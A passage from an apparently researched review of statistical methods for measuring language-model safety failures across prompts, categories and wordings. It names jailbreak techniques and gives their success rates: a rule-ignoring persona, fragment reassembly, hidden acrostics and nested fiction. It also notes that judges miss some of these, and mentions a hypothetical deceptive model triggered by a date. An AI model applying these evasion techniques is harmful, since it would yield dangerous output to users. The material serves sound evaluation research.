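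This success is consistent with the poor prediction for Gemma. In each of these 12 tests, at least 72% of the requests produced a failure within 1,000 attempts, so the result depended much less on requests with tiny failure rates. The tests also extrapolated by a factor of only 10, rather than 30. Finally, the attack methods produce a new prompt on each attempt, so each failure rate is an average over many wordings of a request, not the rate for one fixed text.

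The study also found that ranking attack methods by a single attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. The average failure rate determines the result of a single attempt, but how quickly failures accumulate over repeated attempts depends on how much the rates vary between prompts.

### Ten thousand draws per prompt

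*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller benchmark but sampled each query many more times. The researchers sent each of the 313 harmful queries in StrongREJECT 10,000 times to each of five open models, without any jailbreak. A judge model scored each response on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful response.

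| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase comes from temperature. The model always chose its most likely next word for the single response, but the 10,000 draws used a temperature of 1.0. Still, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen looked equally safe on one response and were ten points apart over the 10,000 draws.

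Judge errors are a bigger concern at this depth. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of queries, even if the model never produced anything harmful. For Olmo, 82% of queries had no flagged response, so the false-flag rate was at most about one in 50,000, assuming that the errors were spread evenly. If the same limit held for the other models, false flags would appear on at most about 18% of their queries. But it may not hold, because a judge can be less reliable on one model's responses than on another's, as Larsen's comparison of Qwen and Llama showed.

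Drawing 10,000 responses to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*. This method takes the draws from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. If x₁, …, xₖ are k responses from the second model, the estimated failure rate of the model under test is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the tested model gives that response, and q is the probability that the second model gives it. If the second model is 100 times as likely as the tested model to give a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every response that the tested model can.

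Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who takes 500 ordinary draws would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Now suppose the tester draws from the second model instead, which fails half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the tested model to give each harmful response. About 250 of the 500 draws would fail, and each would count as 1/5,000 of a failure. The sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the true rate of 0.0001.

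In practice the weights vary from one response to the next, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. The comparison left out queries with no failures in 10,000 ordinary draws, for which the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 0.03%. Some of the estimates are far below that, including one of about five in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary draws can't confirm them.

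### Different wordings of the same request

They then used importance sampling to measure how much the wording of a query matters. Another language model, Grok 3, rewrote 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewritten queries generally kept the original meaning, but their failure rates often differed from the original's by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. For the same query, Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from about one in ten million to 28%, and Qwen's from 0.02% to 45%.

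These examples show the worst rewording in each case, so they overstate the typical change. The tiny starting rates are also uncertain, but the high rates after rewording are easier to check, and ordinary sampling from the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful responses.

The change for Phi-4 is about 12 units of log-odds. In the log-odds fits to the AIR-Bench counts, the standard deviation among all prompts was about 5.5 for both models, so rewording a single request can change the log-odds as much as switching to a very different request. The variance between a benchmark's prompts comes partly from what people ask for and partly from how the benchmark's writers happened to phrase it, and a benchmark with one wording per request can't separate the two. Both count as variation within a category if all the wordings carry the same label.

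This also limits what a tester can conclude from a single prompt. Even 10,000 responses without a failure show only that the model handles that exact wording, and a user with the same aim will probably phrase the request differently.

### Different definitions and settings

Broadwater and Broadwater also tested Qwen on StrongREJECT, drawing 25 responses per query with and without a short system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests. They judged the responses pass or fail, as on AIR-Bench, and found the following.

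| | Without safety prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, first 5 draws | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Failure rate, 25 draws | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Queries failing in first 5 draws | 36 of 313 | 4 of 313 |
| Queries failing in 25 draws | 57 of 313 | 6 of 313 |

The safety prompt cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, mainly because fewer queries failed at all. The queries that still failed did so in 31% of their draws on average, compared with 34% for the larger group that failed without the safety prompt. This is weak evidence because only six queries still failed, but it suggests that a lower overall failure rate need not mean that the remaining problem queries fail less often.

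Failure counts also depend on the scoring rule. Under StrongREJECT's own rubric, where any score above zero counted as a failure, 16 queries failed with the safety prompt instead of six. Without the safety prompt, the counts were closer, at 50 and 57.

In the earlier study of about 90 AIR-Bench prompts, Broadwater tested how the definition of failure affects the measured failure rate. The study used a method called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing to compare GPT-4o with three smaller open models, including Gemma 3n E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Broadwater sampled 100 responses to each prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. When only clearly harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma's failure rate at temperature zero was 5.4% and GPT-OSS's was 1.3%. Adding responses that failed to refuse raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Also adding gibberish left Gemma at 19.5% but raised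 GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma's rate was therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

All four models had fewer failure-free prompts under repeated sampling than with three draws per prompt. Hosted models often give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should be the same every time, so a prompt can fail on only some draws. Raising the temperature had modest effects on most of the models. In a preliminary test on other prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8.

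However, the later study by Broadwater and Broadwater found a failure rate of only 0.63% for Gemma, about one thirtieth of the 19.5% found here with the same definition and benchmark. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain this difference, because with the standard deviation of 5.5 points estimated above, the average of 90 randomly chosen prompts would typically be off by only about 0.6 points. A different system prompt is a plausible cause, since the system prompt had a tenfold effect on Qwen.

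The size of the earlier study is also in some doubt. A conference version, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), describes the same five prompts per category but gives a total of about 225 prompts, which would require 45 categories instead of 18.

### Questions and repeated answers in other tests

In tests of knowledge and reasoning, which included more capable models, Wang found that a beta distribution with a + b = 1 fits the accuracy of language models across questions well. By the formula above, its intraclass correlation is 1/2, so differences between questions and between repeated answers contribute equally to the outcome variance. The AIR-Bench fits are not far from this, with a + b = 0.59 for Qwen and 1.09 for Gemma. Wang's fits combine the answers of several models with similar accuracy, though, so they don't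 describe any one model exactly.

The split between prompt-to-prompt and answer-to-answer variance also depends on temperature. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, most of the variance came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from differences between repeated answers at 0.8. The total variance was about the same at both temperatures. Broadwater and Broadwater used 0.2, so differences between prompts may account for a larger share of the variance in their data than they would for the same models at the higher temperatures common in ordinary use.

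NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of strong models. It fits a log-odds model with an effect for each question to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. That analysis produced the earlier comparison of table problems and logic problems. The paper also reports that more trials per question narrow the confidence interval, even for accuracy on the population of similar questions. None of the three benchmarks measures harmful compliance.

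Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) address an issue more closely related to safety in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program. They examine whether models fail consistently, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, or inconsistently. For each question, they split the error into squared bias, which measures how far the model's average behavior is from the target, and variance, which measures how much its behavior changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

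For pass-or-fail draws, this measure is closely related to the intraclass correlation. If passing is the target and a prompt fails with probability p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Error-incoherence is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p. It equals the probability that, after one failure, a new draw from the same prompt would pass. The beta fits give about 34% for Qwen and 52% for Gemma on AIR-Bench.

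Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, using science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about risky AI behavior. In all of these tests, error-incoherence increased with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. It remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

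Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The safety questions also provide limited evidence on harmful compliance, because most of the analysis used fixed answer options. When the researchers removed the options, they could measure how much the answers varied but not their bias, because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

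### What exists for frontier models

The detailed safety counts all come from small open models. The models tested on AIR-Bench were Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and the largest in Angell and colleagues' study, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. Their version of importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models. They also tested only models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

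Repeated safety tests of proprietary models have used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which are all well behind the current frontier. Hägele and colleagues did their study of error incoherence in the summer of 2025, so even the reasoning models they tested are no newer than that. No public study appears to have run a current frontier model repeatedly on a complete safety benchmark and reported failure counts for each prompt.

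The split may not be the same for these models. Longer reasoning might make their safety failures less consistent, as it did for errors on other tasks, and lower the share of variance between prompts. Better safety training might have the opposite effect if it removes occasional failures and leaves a few prompts on which the models fail almost every time. The results for Qwen and Gemma support neither prediction because those models differ in too many ways.

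Any paying customer has the access needed for ordinary repeated sampling. According to Broadwater, generating and judging one response takes about 1,800 tokens, the word fragments developers charge for. Two draws for every AIR-Bench prompt would therefore take about 20 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion for 150 draws, although reasoning models would need more. The rarity of failures is a harder problem. Claude Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 0.47% on Anthropic's own single-request test with its consumer system prompt. At that rate, one pass through AIR-Bench would produce about 27 failures. The second stage of the two-stage design described earlier, with ten more draws from each prompt that produced a failure, would then take only 270 responses.

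## How much of the difference do category labels explain?

The AIR-Bench counts show that failure rates differ greatly between prompts, but they don't show whether prompts with the same category label fail at similar rates. Without a full three-level fit to a safety benchmark, the closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Messing, who used a knowledge test and a small sample of safety prompts to estimate one variance for categories and another for the items within them.

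### Subjects and questions on MMLU

For the knowledge test, Messing took 200 MMLU questions from eight subjects and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Each model answered every question eight times for every combination of five wordings and three temperatures, giving 72,000 answers in total. A program compared the answers with the key, so the results contain no judge error.

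The April 2026 version of the paper divides the variance of a single answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, as follows.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions within a subject | 0.062 | 43.4% |
| Questions that are harder for some models than for others | 0.030 | 20.6% |
| Repeated answers to one question | 0.028 | 19.8% |
| Questions that are harder in some wordings than in others | 0.011 | 7.6% |
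| Subjects | 0.009 | 6.2% |
| All other sources | 0.004 | 2.5% |

Subjects explain about an eighth of the differences in how hard the questions are for the three models on average (6.2% against 43.4%). For any one model the fraction is probably smaller, because a question can be hard for one model and easy for another. Counting these model-specific differences as variation within subjects lowers the subjects' share to 9%. That figure may be slightly too low, because Messing's statistical model has no term for one AI model being unusually weak in a whole subject and counts such weaknesses as differences between single questions.

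In a later version of the paper, differences within subjects account for 72.2% of the variance of the estimated mean, and differences between subjects account for 7.7%. This variance measures how uncertain the average score is. Averaging over thousands of answers removes almost all the randomness of repeated answers, so differences between questions make up more of the remaining variance.

Messing divides both parts by the number of questions, 200, so the ratio of the two figures still shows that subjects account for about 10% of the differences between questions. Dividing the subject part by 200 makes sense if the eight subjects are the only ones of interest. A tester who saw them as a sample of many possible subjects would divide that part by eight instead, and subjects would then account for 78% of the two parts' combined effect on the mean in the April figures. The choice of subjects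 could therefore be the main reason the average is uncertain, even though most of the variation in difficulty lies within subjects.

Eight subjects are also too few to estimate the share precisely. Even if Messing had known every subject's average exactly, the 95% interval around the estimated share of one eighth would run from about 6% to 37%.

### Thirty-six safety prompts

For the safety test, Messing took three prompts from each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories and sent them to four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. He dropped three refusals, which left 141 responses. Three judge models each labelled every response eight times for each combination of five sets of instructions and three temperatures. Of the resulting 50,760 labels, 94% were "safe".

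The largest part of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Another 28.5% came from repeated labels. Differences between responses in the same category made up 17.9%, and differences between categories 4.2%. The later version has similar figures, with 43.8% for the judges, 20.8% within categories and less than 5% between them. Excluding the variance from judges and repeated labels, the April figures suggest that categories account for 19% of the differences between responses.

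That 19% could easily be due to chance. The judges agreed unanimously on most responses, so the variance split depends on the roughly 6% on which they disagreed, or eight or nine responses spread over 12 categories. When Messing reran the analysis on the log-odds scale, the judges' share rose to 87%, the share within categories fell to 7.2%, and the share between categories was estimated at zero.

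The design may also make categories look more important than they are. Each of the 141 items is one AI model's response to one prompt. The statistical model treats the items as independent, although up to four of them answer the same prompt. Suppose the category labels meant nothing, but the four responses to a prompt always got the same verdict. A category would then have three independent results instead of 12, so its average would vary more by chance than the statistical model allows for. The analysis would wrongly attribute this extra variation to the categories, which would appear to explain 27% of the differences between responses on average. If the verdicts on two AI models' responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, meaningless labels would still appear to explain about 14%.

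In other respects, the design hides differences between prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, and the eight repetitions were repeated judgments of that one answer. The within-category variance therefore combines real differences between prompts with differences between the four models and chance variation in each model's single response. MMLU is the better guide to how variance divides within and between categories when the data are adequate, but it measures knowledge, and refusals may not follow the same pattern.

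Changing the judges would change the shares again. In Messing's analysis, disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 28.3% of the variance with three open-weight judges and 60.6% with three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The category labels did predict fairly well how consistently a judge labels the same response. The variance of repeated labels was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes, although each figure rests on about a dozen responses.

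The share of variance within categories also depends on the scoring format. In a third test, Messing had judges assess the political leaning of 150 responses from five areas of ideology. Differences within areas accounted for 72.4% of the variance when judges rated each response on a five-point scale. That share fell to 13.1% when they compared responses in pairs, because they disagreed much more. Differences between areas were negligible in both formats.

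### Labels or text as predictors of hidden failures

Broadwater and Broadwater provide indirect evidence from a much larger set of safety prompts. They asked which AIR-Bench prompts that passed all five draws of a short run would fail at least once in a 150-draw run. They found 790 of these "hidden failures" among the 4,923 prompts that passed Qwen's short run, and 214 among the 5,610 that passed Gemma's. If category labels explained most of the differences between prompts, a ranking based on labels should identify these failures well.

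To build the rankings, Broadwater and Broadwater trained XGBoost, a standard prediction program, on the results of the short run. One version used only the benchmark's own labels, such as category and subcategory. Another used 35 simple measurements of each prompt's text, including length, readability, misspellings and appeals to authority, along with an *embedding* of the text. The embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then counted the hidden failures in the top tenth of each ranking.

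| Ranking | Qwen, hidden failures in top 493 | Gemma, hidden failures in top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Labels only | 99 (1.25 times random) | 32 (1.50 times) |
| Text measurements only | 196 (2.48 times) | 24 (1.12 times) |
| Embedding only | 193 (2.44 times) | 37 (1.73 times) |
| Text measurements and embedding | 201 (2.54 times) | 40 (1.87 times) |
| Longest prompts first | 65 (0.82 times) | 35 (1.64 times) |

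For Qwen, the text was clearly a better guide than the labels. The gap between 99 and 201 is about seven times what chance would typically produce. For Gemma, the gap between 32 and 40 is no larger than its standard error of about eight, and choosing the longest prompts did slightly better than the labels. Broadwater and Broadwater ran no paired test of the methods and call the comparisons descriptive.

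Most of the 35 text measurements record how a request is written, and only a few record its subject. For Qwen, these measurements worked almost as well as everything else combined. This fits the earlier point that a label describes what a request is about and not why a model fails on it. But for Gemma, the same measurements barely beat random choice.

The experiment also could not measure how much the 314 finest labels would add. To test the rankings on unfamiliar material, Broadwater and Broadwater held out whole groups of prompts that shared one of these labels. The program therefore had no results for any prompt with the same fine label as the one it was scoring, so the label-only ranking could draw only on the coarser labels. The figures of 1.25 and 1.50 measure how well those coarser labels predict failures.

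Hidden failures are also an unusual target, because the prompts that passed all five draws produce only about 9% of Qwen's failures by the earlier estimate, and the variance of failure rates comes mainly from prompts that fail often. A label could be good at picking out prompts that fail half the time even if it is poor at separating a prompt that fails once in 100 draws from one that fails once in 10,000. The results also depend on the choice of program. With the same text data for Qwen, XGBoost found 201 hidden failures, while logistic regression, a simpler method, found only 129.

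Even the best ranking left most of the differences unexplained. A perfect ranking would have filled all 493 of Qwen's places with hidden failures, 6.2 times the random rate. The text ranking reached 2.54 times the random rate and missed three quarters of the hidden failures.

### Disguised requests in a Chinese benchmark

Wording has the same influence on much larger models when people deliberately disguise a request. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese safety benchmark, C-SafeQA, from a policy that lists 269 specific risks in seven broad categories. They wrote each risk as a question and as a statement, then rewrote these with 21 methods for getting past a model's safety training. Four large open models, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, responded once to each of the 9,415 queries. Three judge models labelled the responses,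 a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and safety experts checked a sample.

The published counts give the following rates for all four models together, leaving out responses that the reviewers marked as disputed.

| Method | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Query without any rewriting | 1.8% |
| Forbids the model to use phrases of refusal | 6% |
| Puts the request inside several layers of fiction | 16% |
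| Gives the model a persona that ignores rules | 22% |
| Splits the request into fragments for the model to reassemble | 57% |
| Asks for lines whose first characters spell a harmful phrase | 70% |
| Hides a harmful answer in the first characters of a text | 91% |

Among the rewritten queries, differences between the 21 methods account for about 22% of the outcome variance. All of this variance lies within the subject categories, because Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes the same 33 rewritten versions of every risk, which makes each method equally common in every category. For the seven subjects to explain as much variance as the methods do, their failure rates would need a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points around an average of 20%.

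A benchmark of plain requests would contain much less of this variation, so the 22% is weak evidence about AIR-Bench or AILuminate. Part of the gap between methods may also come from the form of the query, since nine of the methods, including the three with the highest rates above, apply only to statements. A tester with an ordinary judge might see smaller differences, because all seven automated safety judges that Yang and colleagues tested caught fewer of the unsafe responses to the two methods based on first characters.

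The 37,660 responses are public, and the records for rewritten queries include the category label, so anyone could calculate how much of the outcome variance lies between the seven categories. With only one response per query, a single model's results cannot separate differences between queries from chance. Comparing the four models helps because their responses to the same query are separate draws. If two models fail together on a category's queries more often than their overall failure rates in that category predict, chance does not explain the excess. The excess estimates the covariance of the two models' per-query failure rates, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. It therefore sets a minimum for how much failure rates vary within the category, as long as it doesn't come from judges making the same mistake on both responses. But the public files leave out the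 identifiers of the 269 risks, so an analyst could not directly separate the effect of the underlying request from the effect of its wording.

### Category rates on HarmBench

Failure rates can differ a good deal by subject. In Zhang's HarmBench results, described earlier, category rates ranged from zero to 17.5%. Weighted by the number of requests, these differences account for about 5% of the outcome variance across the six models.

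The rest of the split can't be estimated from one response per request, but the AIR-Bench fits suggest a rough range. In those fits, differences between prompts account for 48% to 65% of the outcome variance. If the same held for HarmBench, categories would account for about 7% to 10% of the rate variance, close to the subjects' share on MMLU. This is a guess based on two small models and a different benchmark. As the ten-category example showed, one category can still fail several times as often as the rest when categories account for a share of this size.

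Changing the judge's instructions could affect this result more than any refinement of the statistics. If the copyright failure rate rose to 40%, roughly the lowest rate under the strictest instructions, and the other categories stayed at their averages, the categories' share of the outcome variance would increase from 5% to about 18%.

### The number and quality of labels

The share of variance that labels explain also depends on how many labels the benchmark uses, even if every prompt's failure rate is measured perfectly. By the earlier formula, K labels assigned at random to N prompts explain (K − 1)/(N − 1) of the raw variance in failure rates on average. That is 5.5% for AIR-Bench's finest labels and 11/35, or 31%, for the 12 labels on 36 prompts in Messing's sample.

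The figure can be far from that average when only a few prompts fail. Suppose two of the 36 prompts always fail and the others never do. The categories account for 29% of the variance if those two prompts have different labels and 65% if they share one. A tester who found 65% might conclude that the labels matter a lot, although randomly assigned labels would produce that result about one time in 17.

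An analyst can correct a raw share s for the number of labels with the formula

1 − (1 − s)(N − 1)/(N − K)

which gives zero when s equals the share expected from random labels. A raw share of 20% becomes 15% for 314 labels on 5,694 prompts. For 12 labels on 36 prompts it becomes −17%, which means that the labels did worse than random ones would on average. Messing's method makes a similar correction automatically, so his shares are not subject to the full 31%, but the correction assumes independent items and his items share prompts.

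The analyst can also shuffle the labels among the prompts many times and recalculate the share after each shuffle. If the real labels rarely explain a larger share than the shuffled ones, the data give no good reason to think the real labels predict failure. The shuffles also show how widely the share varies by chance, which the formula does not. If several prompts are versions of one request, the analyst should move them together, since shuffling them separately would understate how large a share chance can produce.

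Splitting a category into smaller ones can never reduce the raw share, and giving every prompt its own label would raise it to 100%. Finer labels will therefore seem to explain more even if the extra distinctions are useless. AIR-Bench has several tiers of labels, and to tell whether the 314 fine labels are better than the coarse ones, an analyst would have to compare corrected shares or test how well each tier predicts the failure rates of new prompts.

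Labelling errors have the opposite effect. If a fraction f of the prompts are labelled at random, each category's average moves towards the overall average by that fraction, and the real variance between categories is multiplied by (1 − f)². With 10% of prompts labelled at random, 19% of the variance between categories is counted as variance within them instead. Labels that are correct but irrelevant to the failures can also hide a pattern. If half of the prompts in every category use an academic pretext, and a model fails on all of those and no others, the category labels would explain none of the variance, even though a label for the pretext would explain all of it.

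### Groups learned from the text

Researchers can use a program to group prompts by their text instead of writing better labels by hand. Llewellyn and Gray first checked whether such groups exist inside the categories of familiar benchmarks. They computed embeddings of the prompts and then the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distances between neighboring prompts with the distances from random points to the nearest prompt. The statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. All 15 sets of prompts, including three from HarmBench, scored above 0.6.

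The HarmBench scores are weak evidence that subject labels miss something. Two of the sets, "standard" and "contextual", contain several subjects each, so their clusters may partly reflect the subjects themselves. The third, copyright, covers a single subject and had the lowest of all 15 scores, 0.609. Real sentences are never scattered at random, so almost any collection of them would probably score above 0.5. Prompts with similar text also need not have similar failure rates.

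To test that last point, Llewellyn and Gray fitted a hierarchical model to four sets of attacks from Garak, an open toolkit for finding security weaknesses in language models. The hierarchical model groups similar prompts and gives each group one success rate, with a uniform prior. It treats the number of groups as unknown and averages over the plausible values. Llewellyn and Gray ran each attack 25 times on two small open language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and predicted the results of prompts they had left out of the fit.

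Grouping reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. The largest improvement was on a set of requests for terminal control codes, where Mamba's error fell from 45.5 to 12.2. Hand-made groups did about equally well, at 12.9. On attacks hidden in texts for translation, Mamba's error fell only from 22.5 to 21.7, and hand-made groups did better, at 18.9. Prompts of a single attack type can therefore have very different success rates, and their wording sometimes indicates which ones have similar rates.

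Grouping can change which model looks safer. On the control-code attacks, the plain average success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With groups based on embeddings, the rates were 26% and 24%, and with the hand-made groups they were 20% and 23%. The averages differ because Llewellyn and Gray weight each group equally, so 20 near-copies of one attack count no more than a single unusual one. This is sensible if the copies are an accident of how the benchmark was built, but the grouped average measures something different from the average over all prompts.

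Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) first presented the method in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, an earlier version of the paper. They used it to compare two model architectures on prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in the text a model processes. They found that accounting for variation between outputs can make such comparisons less conclusive.

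Llewellyn and Gray's model has no level for categories, so it is not the missing three-level fit. It also assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, so it cannot estimate how much prompts differ within a group. They suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. Average success rates also varied by attack type, from 4% to 59% for Mamba. If the four sets were the same size, differences between them would account for 18% of the outcome variance for Mamba and 27% for Pythia. Labels for the type of attack may therefore be more informative than labels for the subject, although four sets are very few and both models are far weaker than current ones.

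Learned groups also need a stricter test than a dozen categories, because there can be so many of them. Under the prior in Llewellyn and Gray's model, the expected number of groups is about half the number of prompts, and even meaningless groups would account for about half of the raw variance if there were that many. Llewellyn and Gray avoided this problem by predicting results for prompts left out of the fit, but their test was fairly easy because they split the data so that a left-out prompt would usually have closely related prompts in the rest. Broadwater and Broadwater used a harder test, holding out all the prompts with the same fine label together.

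Text similarity passed that test too. Broadwater and Broadwater also ranked each prompt by how many of its 20 nearest neighbors in the embedding had failed in the short run, using only neighbors with other fine labels. The top tenth contained 2.31 times as many hidden failures as a random choice for Qwen and 1.82 times as many for Gemma. So prompts that fail often tend to have similar texts even when their fine labels differ, which a table of category averages cannot show. Summaries of whole clusters, such as their size and density, were less reliable, with 2.30 times the random rate for Qwen but only 0.84 times for Gemma.

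When Broadwater and Broadwater added the benchmark's labels and data on neighboring prompts to the text measurements and embeddings, the number of hidden failures in the top tenth changed little, from 201 to 198 for Qwen and from 40 to 44 for Gemma. The coarse labels seem to add little information about hidden failures beyond what the text provides. Testing whether the same is true of the finest labels would require a single hierarchical model with separate effects for the label, the text cluster and the prompt.

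## When do category averages hide risk?

Category averages give the exact expected number of failures if the test prompts are representative of what people ask. Suppose users send a model 800,000 requests about fraud and 200,000 about self-harm in a month, and the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%. The expected number of failures is 8,000 + 1,000 = 9,000. This number is the same whether a few prompts or all of them cause the fraud failures, because the average already includes every prompt. If people choose their requests independently, the chance variation in the total doesn't depend on how the failures are spread across prompts either. If every failure is equally harmful, the expected number of failures also measures the expected harm.

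A large variance within categories is no reason by itself to distrust an average. An average also takes the least sampling to measure, since one response per prompt is enough. But it doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts, which matters when people repeat a prompt, search for one that makes the model fail, or start asking for different things.

### Two categories with the same average

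Categories A and B both have an average failure rate of 1%, and sampling each prompt once cannot distinguish them. In category A, every prompt fails 1% of the time, while in category B, one prompt in 100 always fails and the rest never do.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 requests with random prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a failure when a user repeats one random prompt 100 times | 63% | 1% |
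| Success rate per attempt for someone who has the worst prompt | 1% | 100% |
| Average failure rate if the worst 1% of prompts become 10% of use | 1% | 10% |
| Failures left after repairing the worst 1% of prompts | 99% | none |

If 1,000 users each run one randomly chosen prompt 100 times, both categories produce about 1,000 failures. In A, about 630 users see at least one failure. In B, about ten users see a failure every time, and the other 990 or so see none.

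Someone who wants harmful output and tries prompts at random needs about 100 attempts to get it from either category. The next success in A takes about another 100 attempts, while in B the same prompt works every time, and whoever finds it can post it online for people who would never have searched for it. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore do a lot to protect A but almost nothing to protect B once the prompt is public.

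Real attackers can also change the wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful queries, drawing 100 responses to each. The model gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the queries in their original wording and to 61% in the worst of 25 rewordings. A category that looks like A on its test prompts may therefore be more like B when attackers rephrase them.

Changes in use matter even without an attacker. Let w be a prompt's new share of use divided by its old share, and p its failure rate. The change in the average failure rate is then the covariance of w and p, weighted by the old shares of use, and its size can't exceed

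SD(w) × SD(p)

where SD is the standard deviation. In A, all prompts have the same rate, so SD(p) is zero and no change in use can move the average. The standard deviation of Qwen 2.5 7B's prompt failure rates on AIR-Bench was about 21 percentage points. If SD(w) were 0.5, Qwen's average of 7.5% could rise by as much as 10 points. Gemma 3n E4B's could rise from 0.6% to about 3.4%. These are extremes, because use would have to move precisely towards the prompts that fail most. Changes that have nothing to do with failure rates would mostly cancel out. Still, people who trade jailbreaks push use in exactly that direction.

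*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on failures too rare for random sampling to detect, gives the extreme example of a deceptive model that could behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with earlier dates would show a failure rate of zero, and the rate would jump in 2032 without any change to the model. Hilton considers examining a model's internals more promising than sampling for such cases.

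A and B also need different fixes. In B, a developer can find the failing prompt and fix the model's response to it, although the fix has to work for other wordings of the same request. A has no such prompt, so the developer has to change the model's behavior generally, through training or the system prompt.

### Two precedents from epidemiology

Doctors face a similar choice between treating the people most at risk and lowering everyone's risk a little. Rose (1985) argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that the first strategy often misses most of the cases. Mothers under 30 have the lowest risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, but there are so many of them that they accounted for half of the cases in the data he used, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

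The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If people send one prompt a million times and it fails once in 1,000, it produces 1,000 failures. If they send another prompt only 50 times and it always fails, it produces 50. Ranking prompts by failure rate would put the second one first.

Rose also pointed out that comparisons within a population can't detect a cause that affects everybody. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of who gets the disease would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was genetic. Variance decomposition has the same weakness. If a poor system prompt multiplied every prompt's odds of failure by ten, all the log-odds would rise by the same amount, so their variances between and within categories would not change. An analyst who looked only at those variances would miss the main problem.

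The second precedent concerns how well a group average describes the group's members. In *An Original Stepwise Multilevel Logistic Regression Analysis of Discriminatory Accuracy*, Merlo, Wagner and colleagues (2016) studied 43,291 patients in 218 neighbourhoods of Malmö, Sweden. In poor neighbourhoods, 29% of patients used psychotropic drugs such as antidepressants, compared with 23% in rich ones. Yet after adjusting for age, sex and income, neighbourhoods accounted for only 1.1% of the variance in use on the log-odds scale.

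They then used the AUC to test how well a neighbourhood predicts individual drug use. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen user a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-user, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding the neighbourhood to age, sex and income raised the AUC only from 0.616 to 0.630. For another outcome, whether a patient saw a private or a public doctor, neighbourhoods accounted for 57.8% of the variance and raised the AUC from 0.600 to 0.895. Group averages can therefore be nearly useless or very informative for predicting individual outcomes, even with the same groups in the same city.

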